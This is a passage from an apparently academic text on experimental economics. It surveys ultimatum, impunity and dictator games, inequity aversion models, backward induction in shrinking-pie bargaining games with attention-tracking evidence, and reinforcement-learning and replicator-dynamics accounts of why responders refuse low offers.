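In the standard ultimatum game, rejecting an offer equalises the two players' earnings and punishes the proposer. The impunity game removes both effects because the proposer keeps what she claimed whatever happens, and the responder decides only whether to take his own share. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) that 30 to 40 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the standard game.

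Inequity aversion predicts no such refusals. Suppose the responder is offered 2 dollars and the proposer keeps 8 either way. Accepting gives the responder a utility of 2 − 6a, where a measures how much he dislikes being behind. Refusing gives him −8a, because the gap grows from 6 dollars to 8. Accepting is better by 2 + 2a, so the more he dislikes being behind, the stronger his reason to take the money. He also can't be punishing the proposer, who loses nothing if he refuses.

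A responder might still refuse an offer to show the proposer that he is angry. To test this, Yamagishi and colleagues ran a private version in which the proposer never learned of the response, and the refusal rate was similar. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions*, a later study, also found refusals in private, but significantly more in public, where responders could be concerned about their reputation. The wish to send a message may therefore explain some refusals, but clearly not all.

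Economists and psychologists disagree about whether a responder who rejects an unfair offer is rational. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) contrasts two accounts. In one, the responder refuses because he prefers the result, such as a more equal outcome or a punished proposer. In the other, anger overrides his preferences and he ignores the consequences. Yamagishi and colleagues take an emotional view and see anger as a commitment device. People treat someone better if they know he will refuse an insulting offer even at his own expense, so a tendency to get angry may benefit him in the long run even though he loses money this time.

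Private refusals do not settle whether a preference explains rejections, because someone may prefer getting nothing to accepting an insulting offer even if nobody knows. We would need to see whether people weigh pride against money consistently, for example by refusing less often as the sum grows. The experiments show that if refusals come from a preference, it cannot always be a preference about who ends up with how much. They are also consistent with habit, because someone used to objecting to bad offers might refuse without considering that this has no effect on the proposer.

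### One person's choices in several games

A group's average can fit a model even if few of its members do. Testing consistency directly requires several choices from each person. James Andreoni and John Miller collected such choices in 2002 with a series of dictator games in which the cost of giving varied.

Suppose a woman has 10 tokens to divide between herself and another person. In one game, each token is worth $1 if she keeps it and $2 if she gives it away. In another, the values are reversed. If she gives away 2 tokens in the first game, she gets $8 and the other person gets $4. If she gives away 8 in the second, she gets $4 and the other person gets $8. No utility function that rises with both people's money can explain this pair of choices. In the first game, she could have chosen $5 for herself and $10 for the other person, which gives both of them more than $4 and $8 would. She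 chose $8 and $4 instead, so she must prefer $8 and $4 to $4 and $8. In the second game, she could have chosen $10 and $5, which gives both of them more than $8 and $4 would. She chose $4 and $8 instead, so she must prefer $4 and $8 to $8 and $4, which contradicts her first choice.

*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) reports that Andreoni and Miller found most people's choices to be consistent. Raymond Fisman and colleagues later had people play many more dictator games, enough to estimate a utility function for each person. These results indicate that people's preferences about other people's money can be as orderly as their preferences about goods in a shop, which counts against the view that generosity is confusion or whim.

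Choosing among gifts is easier than bargaining, though, and the dictator does not have to react to anyone. In 2003, Andreoni, Marco Castillo and Ragan Petrie studied a modified ultimatum game in which each person played both roles. Those who demanded more as responders tended to offer more as proposers. A general taste for equality could produce this pattern, but so could a belief that other people are like them. A selfish proposer who would refuse 3 dollars may assume that others would too, and so offer more.

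Blanco and colleagues compared the same people's choices in four games, each starting with £20 at stake. They recruited 72 non-economics students and did not tell them the results of one game before they played the next. Eleven gave answers that did not yield a single threshold for accepting offers, for instance by accepting one offer and refusing a better one that was still below half, so the analysis covers the other 61.

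The experimenters used the ultimatum game to estimate each person's weight on being behind (a). If someone's minimum acceptable offer was £8, they put the true threshold at £7.50, which implies a = 1.5. They measured the weight on being ahead (b) with a modified dictator game. Each dictator chose repeatedly between keeping the whole £20 and an equal split, which ranged from nothing to £20 each. Someone who first preferred the equal split at £12 each was willing to give up about £8.50 to avoid being so far ahead, which implies b = 0.425.

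Blanco and colleagues then used the two weights to predict behaviour in two other games. In a public-good game, each player had £10 and could contribute any part of it, and each player received 70 pence for every pound contributed by either of them. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players chose in turn whether to cooperate. They got £14 each if both cooperated and £10 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, she got £7 and the other player got £17. A second mover who defects after her partner cooperates earns £3 more than if she had cooperated but ends up £10 ahead of her partner, so she should defect only if b is below 0.3.

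The table uses the detailed counts from Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006), a working-paper version with the same title. Its counts of ultimatum offers leave out two people who offered more than half.

| Choice | Who should make it | Number who should | Number who did | Of those who should, how many did | Of the rest, how many did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | b above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
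| Contribute nothing to the public good | b below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Exploit a partner who has cooperated | b below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |
| Cooperate when moving first | a below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |

The totals for equal offers and contributions were close to the model's predictions (29 people against a predicted 33, and 17 against a predicted 20), but the model largely failed to predict which people would make these choices. Nearly half of those predicted to offer an equal split did not, and most of those predicted to contribute nothing gave something. Mistaken beliefs about the other player cannot explain either group's behavior, because the model predicts the same choices for them whatever the other player does. Beliefs do matter for a first mover in the prisoner's dilemma and for people outside these groups. The weights significantly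 helped to predict individual behavior only for the decision to exploit a cooperative partner, and the model's predicted total for that decision was badly wrong.

About a third of the players followed a recognisable pattern across the bargaining and cooperation games, so the choices were not random. Nine offered half, cooperated in both positions and contributed at least half their money, while eleven did the opposite throughout. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the inequity aversion model captures a different motive in each game, and that a person with one strong motive need not have the others. This damages inequity aversion more than it damages the rational actor model, because people may well have stable preferences that inequity aversion's two parameters fail to describe. Until someone describes those preferences better, economists cannot use a responder's rejections to predict much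 else that he does.

### Generous and selfish people who refuse

If people refused low offers because they valued fairness in general, we would expect generous dictators to refuse the most. Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues found in 2014 that some demanding responders share generously as dictators, while others keep the money. Similarly, Blanco and colleagues found that how much people minded being behind was practically uncorrelated with how much they minded being ahead. Of the 61 people, 23 minded being ahead more than being behind, which Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out.

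Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, try to explain both kinds of responder with one model. They keep Fehr and Schmidt's two weights and add a moral one, m, between 0 and 1. A person with a high m considers what he would earn if the other player used his strategy. That strategy consists of an offer and a minimum acceptable offer, since he might have played either role. His moral concern counts against demanding more than he would offer, because two people who did so would never agree.

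The effect on refusals is easiest to see when utility is proportional to money and the responder would accept his own offer. Raising his minimum a little then leaves the imagined bargain with a copy of himself unchanged. What he earns from the actual proposer gets only the weight 1 − m, while his dislike of being behind keeps its full weight. So he accepts a share s when

(1 − m)s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which gives a threshold of a/(1 − m + 2a).

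With no moral concern, this is Fehr and Schmidt's threshold. A responder with a = 0.2 then refuses anything below a seventh of the pie. If he also has m = 0.6, he refuses anything below a quarter. If a = 0, the threshold is zero at any level of moral concern. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call the parameter a "spite" and conclude that spite is necessary and sufficient for refusing positive offers, while moral concern amplifies it. In their account, a generous responder who refuses has a little spite and a lot of moral concern, and a selfish one has more spite and moderate moral concern.

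They also estimated the model from another experiment's data. They sorted people into three types and found that two would refuse some positive offers. Of these two, one would give nothing as a dictator and the other a substantial share. This matches the pattern Brañas-Garza and colleagues found, although the predicted minimum offers were well below those people state.

In this model, "spite" means disliking being behind, and nothing else in the formula could make anyone refuse money, so the conclusion is less surprising than the word suggests. The more useful result is that a person can refuse a low offer without wanting equality when he is ahead. Like Fehr and Schmidt's model, this one depends only on payoffs, so it does not explain why people accept lower offers from a computer than from a person, or why they refuse money even when the proposer keeps her share.

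Rotemberg also doubts that people feel spite towards strangers all the time. In a 1998 model by David Levine, 72 percent of people would pay more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar. Rotemberg thinks that such people would commit a great deal of vandalism. In Charness and Rabin's experiments, by contrast, 73 percent gave up 100 units so that someone else could gain 400. Rotemberg proposes instead that most people are mildly altruistic and become angry only with someone who shows less altruism than the minimum they expect. That would fit the experiments in which the proposer's alternatives mattered, because a proposer who passes up an equal split reveals more selfishness than one who chooses the better of two bad offers.

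### The repair shop

Güth calls this kind of work a "neoclassical repair shop", where economists add a motive to the standard theory whenever an experiment contradicts it. He and Kliemt argue that utility functions appealed to economists because they could start from preferences that already reflected every consideration, and so leave psychology out of their analysis. If economists now add psychological findings to the functions one by one, they are trying to do psychology in "a framework meant to avoid psychology". Güth and Kliemt add that some motives may operate only when a person is reacting to someone else. If so, a single function covering both roles would be wrong.

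The charge has some merit because, as Güth and Kocher point out, the ultimatum game guided the development of these theories. They counted 27 mentions of it in Fehr and Schmidt's article and 53 in Bolton and Ockenfels's. Reproducing the game's results is little evidence for a model designed around them. The comparison of individuals across four games was a much harder test, and inequity aversion mostly failed it.

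Van Damme does not share Güth's criticism and says he believes in gradual improvement. In his contribution to the article by van Damme and colleagues, he writes that the data reject theories in which people care only about outcomes, and he doubts that even a theory that fit the data well would show what explains the results. He still thinks such theories may help economists reach better ones.

So far, the evidence favours van Damme on this point. Because Fehr and Schmidt stated their theory as a formula, experimenters could derive its predictions for offers made by a computer, or for rejections that cost the proposer nothing, and see where they failed.

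Van Damme's own benchmark is Adam Smith's view that people care about how others see them and, ultimately, about what they think of themselves. Such a person might well refuse an insulting offer in private. Van Damme admits that he has not managed to model this view satisfactorily. Game theorists have a framework in which beliefs directly affect utility, but it derives those beliefs entirely from the game being played, whereas real players have experience of earlier games. He suggests that a satisfactory theory may have to analyse games in combination.

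## Whether bargainers reason backwards in games of several rounds

A responder in the one-round ultimatum game can work out his payoffs with one subtraction, so his refusals are weak evidence of how well people reason. In the 1980s, economists turned to games in which the players take turns making offers and the sum shrinks after each refusal. To choose a good first offer, a player has to think through later rounds that may never take place. These games are therefore a harder test of backward induction. Experimenters later found a way to record whether players look at the information they would need for it.

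### Solving a game with a shrinking pie

Camerer and Johnson (1993), in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, used a three-round game between two players. The first player proposes a division of a $5.00 pie. If the second player refuses, the pie shrinks to $2.50 and the second player makes an offer. If the first player refuses that, the pie shrinks to $1.25 and the first player makes a final offer. If the second player refuses again, both get nothing. The shrinking pie represents the cost of delay, such as the pay and profits lost in a strike.

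Suppose both players care only about their own money and each knows this about the other. Working back from the end gives the following:

1. Round three is a one-round ultimatum game, so the first player would keep practically all of the $1.25.
2. In round two, the second player would have to offer her $1.25 to get her agreement, and would keep the other $1.25.
3. In round one, she therefore has to offer him $1.25, and she keeps $3.75.

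The responder accepts the first offer at once, and the later rounds never happen. If the three pies are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the first offer should be p₂ − p₃. The size of the first pie does not affect the offer as long as that pie is large enough. So to find the right offer, a selfish player needs to know the sizes of the second and third pies, even though neither will be divided.

Adding rounds moves the solution back and forth. When the pie halves after each refusal, the first player should get everything in a one-round game, half in a two-round game, three quarters in a three-round game and five eighths in a four-round game. Ariel Rubinstein solved the game with no last round in 1982. Backward induction has no end to start from there, but after two refusals the first player faces the same problem as at the beginning, only with a smaller pie. Let d₁ be the fraction of its value that money keeps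 for the first player when agreement comes a round later, and d₂ the same fraction for the second player. Let x be the share she gets when it is her turn to propose, and y the share he gets when it is his turn. She has to offer him what waiting is worth to him, which is d₂y, and he would have to offer her d₁x. Therefore

x = 1 − d₂y and y = 1 − d₁x, which together give x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect outcome and that the players agree immediately. If the pie halves each round, the first player gets two thirds. A player who loses less by waiting gets more. If both lose the same small fraction each round, they split the pie almost equally.

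### The dispute over the first experiments

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested a two-round game in 1985. The pie was 100 pence in the first round and 25 pence in the second, so a first player who reasoned backwards would have tried to keep 75 pence. Newcomers tended to propose an equal split. The researchers then gave the opening move to people who had just been second players, and their demands clustered around 75 pence. Playing second had given them reason to notice how little is left after a refusal. However, the instructions told people they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings, which may have changed some players' aims.

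Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz answered by varying how fast the pie shrank between rounds. When the second pie was a tenth of the first, the first player should, by backward reasoning, have kept 90 percent, but the average demand was 67 percent. When the second pie was nine tenths of the first, the first player should have kept only 10 percent, but the average demand was 59 percent. Güth and Tietz concluded that subgame-perfect equilibrium "loses all its predictive power when its payoff implications become socially unacceptable" (quoted in Zwick and Mak, *Gaming with Fairness*).

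A taste for fairness explains the first of these results better than the second. When the pie shrank slowly, a first player who wanted equal shares would have asked for 50 percent, and a selfish one who reasoned backwards would have asked for 10. On average, first players asked for more than either, leaving the second player 41 percent. The second player could have expected 45 percent by refusing, even if he would then have proposed an equal split of the remaining 90. Many first players seem to have overlooked how strong his position was.

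In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel replicated the two-round result of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton and added games with three and five rounds. They chose the amounts to be divided so that a selfish first player should offer $1.25 in every game.

| Game | Pies | Predicted offer | Second pie | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds | $5.00, $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
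| Three rounds | $5.00, $2.50, $1.25 | $1.25 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Five rounds | $5.00, $1.70, $0.58, $0.20, $0.07 | $1.25 | $1.70 | $2.50 |

First players tended to offer about the size of the second pie in all three games. A selfish person would offer that amount if she looked only one round ahead, because she would treat round two as an ultimatum game in which the other player could keep everything. In a two-round game, this shortcut gives the same offer as full backward induction, so the good fit in 1985 does not show that people can reason back through more rounds. In the three-round game, the shortcut leads even a selfish player to offer an equal split.

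### Refusing an offer and then asking for less

Ochs and Roth (1989) varied the cost of delay separately for each player. In their two-round games, people bargained over $30 ten times, each time with a new opponent. Each player's money kept either 40 or 60 percent of its value in the second round. Second players refused 16 percent of first offers. After 81 percent of these refusals, they proposed a division that would give them less money than they had just turned down.

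Suppose money keeps 40 percent of its value from one round to the next for both players. A player who refuses $10 out of $30 and then proposes an equal split will get only $6 if the other player agrees. Ochs and Roth reanalysed earlier experiments and found the same pattern, and suggested that people had goals besides money that the experimenters had not controlled for. In Zwick and Mak's summary, bargainers dislike being treated unfairly and look for the least that the other side will accept. They stress that the pattern does not mean people were trying to be fair.

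These counterproposals are consistent with a preference for equal division. The man in the example gives up $4 to replace a gap of $10 with an equal split. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion, accepting gives him a utility of 10 − 10a, where a is the weight he puts on being behind, and his own proposal gives him 6, so he prefers his proposal if a is above 0.4. But he would make the same counterproposal if he refused first and only then worked out what the smaller pie was worth. Ochs and Roth's result therefore rules out players who are both selfish and good at reasoning, but it does not show which of the two assumptions is false.

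According to Zwick and Mak, Binmore and his colleagues held that people facing a new problem settle on equal division as an obvious compromise, then replace it with strategic calculation once they understand the game. Binmore's side did not deny that people care about fairness. Güth's side thought that ideas of justice limit how far people will exploit an advantage, even one they fully understand. Zwick and Mak call the debate a draw.

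### Games without a fixed last round

Some experiments based on Rubinstein's unlimited game strongly contradicted his predictions, and others strongly supported them. In 1990, Eythan Weg and colleagues had people divide 60 Israeli shekels that lost value with each delay. In one condition, the money kept 90 percent of its value for the first player and 50 percent for the second, so by Rubinstein's formula the first player should have received 91 percent of the total. She should have received 60 percent when the money kept 67 percent of its value for both players, and 18 percent when the first condition's values were reversed. The average final offers to first players came out in the opposite order, and they did not move closer to the predictions as players gained experience.

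Weg and colleagues found that a model of equal money payoffs fitted much better, which probably explains the reversed order. When talks go on for several rounds, the player whose money loses value faster needs a larger share of the pie to end up with the same amount. Bargainers who wanted equal payoffs would therefore have given the larger share to that player, who was in the weaker position.

In the same year, Amnon Rapoport and colleagues changed only the form of the delay cost. Players divided 30 shekels, and each refusal now cost each player a fixed sum, such as 0.10 shekels for one and 2.50 for the other. Rubinstein's theory predicts that the player with the lower cost takes everything if she moves first. With experience, players with the lower cost generally obtained what the theory predicts.

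The fixed-cost game may be easier to understand, because a player only has to see which side loses less by waiting. Retaliation is also less worthwhile, since the weaker player loses 2.50 shekels by refusing and costs the other player only 0.10. Zwick and Mak suggest that people insist less on fairness when it costs them more.

In 1994, Weg and Rami Zwick let some responders quit, which ended the game with nothing for either player. Quitting is an empty threat between selfish players, so the option should not have affected the bargaining. The players bargained over $20, with delay costs of $2.00 for one and $0.10 for the other. The third time players moved first with the lower cost, they got at least 80 percent of the money in 59 percent of games without the option to quit, and in none of the games with it. Yet responders used the option in only 4 of 108 games.

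The option to quit hardly makes the game more difficult, but it makes revenge much cheaper. A responder who is offered $2 out of $20 can now quit, giving up $2 to deprive the proposer of $18. So the modest demands in these games probably reflect fear of retaliation more than an inability to see who has the advantage.

### Recording which pies people look at

Offers and refusals had not settled the dispute, so Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer, Sankar Sen and Talia Rymon recorded what people looked at before they decided. Their 2002 paper, *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, used three-round games with pies of about $5.00, $2.50 and $1.25. The computer screen hid each amount in a box. Players could open a box by moving the cursor onto it, as often as they liked but only one at a time, and the program recorded the order and length of their looks. The experimenters told everyone the rules,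 varied the pies slightly from game to game, and did not let players write the amounts down.

The average first offer was $2.11, far from the predicted $1.25 and similar to offers in games without hidden boxes. *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* (Crawford 2006) reports that 19 percent of the players never opened the box for the second pie and 10 percent never opened the one for the third. Players spent 60 to 75 percent of their looking time on the first pie, 20 to 30 percent on the second and only 5 to 10 percent on the third. They mostly moved from earlier rounds to later ones, whereas someone reasoning backwards would probably start with the third pie, compare it with the second, and then move to the first.

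This is direct evidence about reasoning because, unlike a refusal, it can be interpreted without knowing what the player wants. A player who never learns the size of the third pie cannot have worked out an offer that depends on it, whether she is selfish, generous or vengeful. Crawford explains that the equilibrium offer depends on the second and third pies even when players have social preferences, although the first pie may then matter too. If her offer matches the equilibrium, she reached it by some means other than backward reasoning.

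A player who opens every box is harder to interpret, since she could memorise the three amounts in any order and do the calculation in her head. Crawford replies that people in such experiments look at the same numbers repeatedly, which suggests that they calculate from the screen rather than from memory. Johnson and colleagues also found that players who looked more at the later pies, or moved backwards more often, tended to make or accept offers closer to the prediction. The correlation was weak, but it was in the direction we would expect if looking ahead affected decisions.

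Not looking ahead can be reasonable. A proposer who has decided to offer half, because it is fair or because she feels sure it will be accepted, may see no need to open the other boxes. Her search still shows that she did not reason backwards, but she may have stopped once she had an offer she considered good enough, much as Güth and Kliemt's proposer does. To find out whether she would reason backwards if she had no need to be fair, the experimenters had to change her opponent.

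### Computer opponents and lessons in backward induction

Johnson and colleagues next had people bargain with a computer and told them it would play like a rational, self-interested person. After four games, the researchers taught the same people how backward induction works, without telling them which boxes to open, and let them continue playing. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998) give the average offers in a working-paper version of the study.

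| Opponent and preparation | Average first offer | Distance from the predicted $1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Another person, no lesson | $2.11 | $0.86 above |
| Computer, no lesson | $1.84 | $0.59 above |
| Computer, after the lesson | $1.22 | $0.03 below |

A person has little reason to be fair to a computer and no reason to fear its anger. Models in which players reason perfectly but care about inequality or kindness therefore imply that offers should fall to $1.25 when people play a computer. Offers fell by only 27 cents, and people searched in much the same way as before. After the lesson, offers were almost exactly as predicted, and people searched in nearly the order that backward induction requires. This also supports using search as evidence, because people known to be reasoning backwards do look at the boxes in the expected order.

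The quick success of the lesson suggests that most people can easily do the calculation. They had not thought to start from the end. This fits Simon's description of people who consider only part of a problem better than it fits a hard limit on arithmetic ability. A player's failure to reason backwards in her first games is therefore weak evidence about how she would play after instruction or practice.

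Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, describes three kinds of player whom Johnson and colleagues identified from the players' searches. Some treated the first round as an ultimatum game, others looked one round ahead, and the rest looked two rounds ahead, as the solution requires. Those who looked further ahead came closer to the predicted decisions. An average offer such as $1.84 can hide large differences between these players. A selfish player who looks one round ahead should offer about $2.50, while one who treats the first round as an ultimatum game should offer a rational computer almost nothing.

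### How much of the gap comes from limited reasoning

The simplest calculation starts with the 86-cent gap between the average offer to another person and the predicted offer. Replacing the person with a computer removed 27 cents of the gap, or about a third, and the lesson removed the rest. Johnson and colleagues therefore attributed most of the gap to limited computation and some of it to fairness. Crawford, summarising the same research, attributes roughly half to revenge motives and half to cognitive limits.

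The shares are uncertain partly because the two causes can interact. A player who has not looked ahead does not know that $1.25 would be enough, so she may offer a computer more even though she has no wish to be generous. The 27-cent fall can then understate how much fairness would matter to someone who understood the game. To measure that, the experimenters would need to teach people the game first and then compare their offers to other trained people with their offers to a computer.

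The closest result comes from games between trained and untrained people. Johnson and colleagues report that offers there ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the predicted $1.25 and $2.11, even though one of the players knew how to solve the game. The remaining gap may come partly from the trained player's concern for fairness and partly from her correct belief that an untrained opponent would refuse $1.25. That belief reflects good reasoning about someone else's limits or motives and should not count as a failure of her own reasoning.

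Replacing the human opponent with a computer also changes more than the role of fairness. A proposer who learns that her opponent is rational and selfish no longer has to guess how it will respond, so even a purely selfish proposer might lower her offer. Crawford adds that a computer removes social preferences only if players do not see the experimenters, who keep the money that nobody wins, as their human opponents. And someone who has just had a lesson in backward induction may offer $1.22 partly because she thinks the experimenters want that answer. The division into two thirds and one third is best read as a rough estimate for one game, but the finding that both causes matter is much more secure.

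### Testing the two steps of backward induction

Binmore, McCarthy and colleagues (2002) allowed from the start that people care about each other's payoffs, and examined whether people with such preferences still respect backward induction. They divided it into two requirements:

- Subgame consistency: people play the last part of a game in the same way whether it stands alone or follows earlier moves.
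- Truncation consistency: if the experimenter replaces the last part of a game with fixed payments equal to what players would get there, they play the earlier part as before.

To test these, they compared two-round bargaining games with one-round games in which a refusal paid each player a set amount, and they varied those amounts. Suppose that refusing the first offer leads to a second round that will leave the second player with $3 and the first with $2. The second player should then treat the first offer exactly as he would in a one-round game where a refusal pays him $3 and the first player $2. In the second round, the two should bargain as they would over the same sum with no earlier offer.

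Binmore and colleagues found systematic violations of both requirements. This is evidence against theories in which people reason perfectly and care only about the final division of the money, because such people should satisfy both. It counts less against Weibull's view that preferences apply to the whole course of play. A second player who has just received an insulting offer may want something different from one who starts with the same pie and no grievance, which would violate subgame consistency without any error in reasoning.

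Limited foresight is a natural explanation for the failure of truncation consistency. A player can easily see that a refusal pays $3, but he has to predict the other player's behaviour to see that a second round is worth $3. Uncertainty could have a similar effect, since the fixed payment is certain and the outcome of further bargaining is not. The two-part test therefore locates where backward induction fails more precisely than a single offer can, but it still relies on players' decisions, so researchers cannot use it to observe the missing step as they can with the hidden boxes.

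### Later studies of attention

Some economists reject this sort of evidence in principle. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2005 that economic theory was meant to explain decisions, so economists should test it only with decisions. Crawford answers that opening a box is a voluntary, conscious act and therefore a decision. He also argues that a model will predict badly in a new game if it ignores how people reached their choices, because the same way of thinking may produce a different pattern of mistakes there. For example, an economist who attributed every $2.11 offer to generosity would wrongly expect equally generous offers after a lesson in backward induction.

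Crawford, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Bruno Broseta extended the method in 2001 to games in which two players choose at the same time and a table shows the payoffs from each combination of choices. The order in which a player looks at the payoffs can then give clues to her motives as well as her reasoning. A player who compares her own payoffs across her choices is working out what pays her best, and one who compares the other player's payoffs across his choices is thinking about his incentives. If she keeps looking back and forth between her payoff and his for the same outcome, she may be judging whether the outcome is fair. Tracking how a responder looks at an offer could likewise help to show whether he minds the difference between the two shares or is thinking only about his own money.

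In 2006, Costa-Gomes and Crawford studied games in which each player tries to guess a number close to some multiple of the other's guess. Most people departed systematically from equilibrium. Decisions that followed a clear pattern almost always looked like those of rational, self-interested people who understood the rules but had too simple a picture of how others think. For example, some people chose as if they wrongly believed the other player guessed at random, and their guesses were the best ones given that belief. These games give people little occasion to be fair, though, so they can't show how common this mistake is in bargaining.

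Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring attention and strategic behavior in games with private information*, recorded mouse movements in games where players have different information. People again often failed to look at payoffs they needed to know, and their choices moved only modestly towards equilibrium over 40 trials.

Larger prizes do not remove the problem either. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) used more than 40 years of data from the American television show *The Price Is Right*. In one part of the show, contestants take turns spinning a wheel and decide whether to spin again, knowing that others will follow. They do not bargain, so no one can make an unfair offer, and a contestant can find the best choice by backward induction. Even with valuable prizes at stake, contestants showed limited foresight, though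 their choices improved over the years.

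## Learning, repetition and habits brought from everyday bargaining

In simulations reported in two 1995 articles, players learn by trying different actions and repeating those that pay more. They do not work out the game's solution or care about fairness, yet many remain ready to refuse low offers for a very long time. These results complicate the expectation that responders who refuse low offers by mistake will stop with practice, once they have seen how much they lose by refusing.

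### A rule for learning from payoffs

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, wanted a learning rule that fits two old findings in psychology. People and animals tend to repeat choices that have turned out well, and they learn fast at first and more slowly later. In the basic model, a player has a number called a propensity for each of her strategies. She plays strategy k with a probability equal to its share of the total,

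pₖ = qₖ / (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ),

and if it earns her x, she adds x to qₖ and leaves the other propensities alone. She only has to notice what she earned. She needs no beliefs about the other player and does not look ahead.

Roth and Erev simplified the ultimatum game to a pie of 10 and whole-number offers from 1 to 9. Each responder has a minimum acceptable offer in the same range. Each player's propensities for the nine strategies add up to 10 at the start. Suppose they are all equal, at 1.11 each, so that the player uses each strategy 11 percent of the time. The proposer offers 3, and the responder, whose minimum is 2, accepts. The proposer earns 7, which raises her propensity to offer 3 to 8.11 and her total to 17, so she will offer 3 again with probability 8.11/17, or 48 percent. The responder earns 3, so his propensity to set a minimum of 2 rises to 4.11 out of 13, or 32 percent.

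After a refusal, both players earn nothing and their propensities don't change. Each agreement increases the sum of a player's propensities, so later payoffs have less effect on the probabilities of that player's choices. Once a proposer's sum has reached 100, earning 7 from an offer can raise the probability of making that offer again by at most 7 percentage points.

Even at the start, responders learn little from accepting a low offer. If a responder accepts an offer of 1, the probability that he uses the same minimum again rises from 11 to 19 percent. If a proposer offers 5 and the responder accepts, the probability that she repeats the offer rises from 11 to 41 percent. Proposers therefore give up low offers faster than responders learn to accept them. Once low offers are rare, responders seldom get a chance to learn that they earn more by accepting them.

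### The best-shot and market games

In two other games, the same rule moves quickly toward the very unequal result expected of selfish players. In one of them, the best-shot game, two people choose one after the other how much to contribute to something they both enjoy, and only the larger contribution counts. Each unit costs the contributor 82 cents. The first four units are worth a total of $3.70 to each player, and a fifth would add only 80 cents, less than it costs. If the first mover contributes nothing, a selfish second mover should therefore contribute four units. The second mover then earns 42 cents, and the first mover earns $3.70.

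Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth had people play this game ten times with changing partners. When the players knew each other's payoffs, every first mover had learned by the ninth round to contribute nothing. When they knew only their own payoffs, first movers also shifted toward contributing nothing, but more slowly. In the market game that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, the share of buyers' bids at the highest possible prices ranged from almost 40 percent to over 70 percent by round ten.

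The first mover in the best-shot game quickly learns to contribute nothing because this earns her more on average even if the second mover rarely contributes in response. She would earn 42 cents by contributing 4 herself, so she does better by contributing nothing if the second mover contributes 4 in response more than about 11 percent of the time. A proposer in the ultimatum game who could have 5 out of 10 for certain does better by offering 1 only if responders accept it more than 56 percent of the time. Responders who are slow to learn to accept low offers can therefore discourage proposers from making them, but second movers who learn equally slowly in the best-shot game do not discourage the first mover from contributing nothing.

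Roth and Erev started their simulated players from the choices real players had made in the first two rounds. The figures here come from a version of the model in which players also experiment a little and gradually forget. In the best-shot game with known payoffs, the probability that the first mover contributed nothing rose from 59 percent to 78 percent after ten rounds and 93 percent after 100. In the American version of the market game, the share of buyers bidding the top price rose from 8 percent after ten rounds to 67 percent after 100. In the American ultimatum game, the simulated proposers demanded 5.1 on average after ten rounds, 5.3 after 100 and 5.6 after 1,000. Starting points mattered much more in the ultimatum game than in the market game, so small initial differences between countries persisted or grew.

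When Roth and Erev started the simulated ultimatum players at random and let them forget gradually, demands approached the selfish equilibrium, but very slowly. After 100,000 rounds, 8 was the most common demand in 80 of 100 simulations. In another version, where strategies that players hardly used died out, the selfish demand of 9 was the most common in only 5 of 100 simulations. A ten-round experiment would not reveal such differences, and Roth and Erev argue that economists should pay more attention to a learning model's predictions for the first rounds than to its long-run predictions.

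The best-shot results are also hard to explain by inequity aversion. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, contributing 4 is worth 0.42 − 3.28a to the second mover, where a is the weight he puts on earning less than the other player. Contributing nothing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so he should prefer it if a is above about 0.13. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution of a, 70 percent of people are above that level, and they would also prefer contributing nothing to contributing a smaller amount. Yet in the first two rounds with known payoffs, only about one in six second movers in this position contributed nothing. There were only about ten such cases, but one in six is far below 70 percent. A theory in which people react to others' intentions can explain this behavior more easily, because the first mover could have avoided the unequal result only by taking a much smaller payoff.

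Reinforcement does not explain why some responders refuse low offers in the first round. Roth and Erev took those refusals from the data and used reinforcement to explain later play. They suspect that players' knowledge and beliefs mainly affect their first choices, and that players then adapt in similar ways.

### A game with two offers

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, reached a similar conclusion by studying large populations of proposers and responders. To show why it holds, they reduced the ultimatum game to two offers. A high offer gives both players 2, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if he refuses.

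Let x be the share of proposers who make the high offer and y the share of responders who would accept the low one. A high offer always earns the proposer 2, while a low offer earns her 3y on average. The low offer is therefore better for her only if more than two thirds of responders would accept it. A responder who would refuse the low offer earns the same as one who would accept it when the offer is high and 1 less when it is low, so he earns 1 − x less on average.

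Gale and colleagues assume that a strategy spreads at a rate that depends on how much more it earns than the average strategy in its population. Biologists call this replicator dynamics. In this game, it gives two equations:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

The last factor in the second equation, 1 − x, is the share of proposers who make low offers. If half of responders would accept a low offer and half of proposers make one, y rises at a rate of 0.125. With the same responders, if only one proposer in 100 makes a low offer, y rises 50 times more slowly. When nobody makes one, responders who would refuse one lose nothing, so y stops rising.

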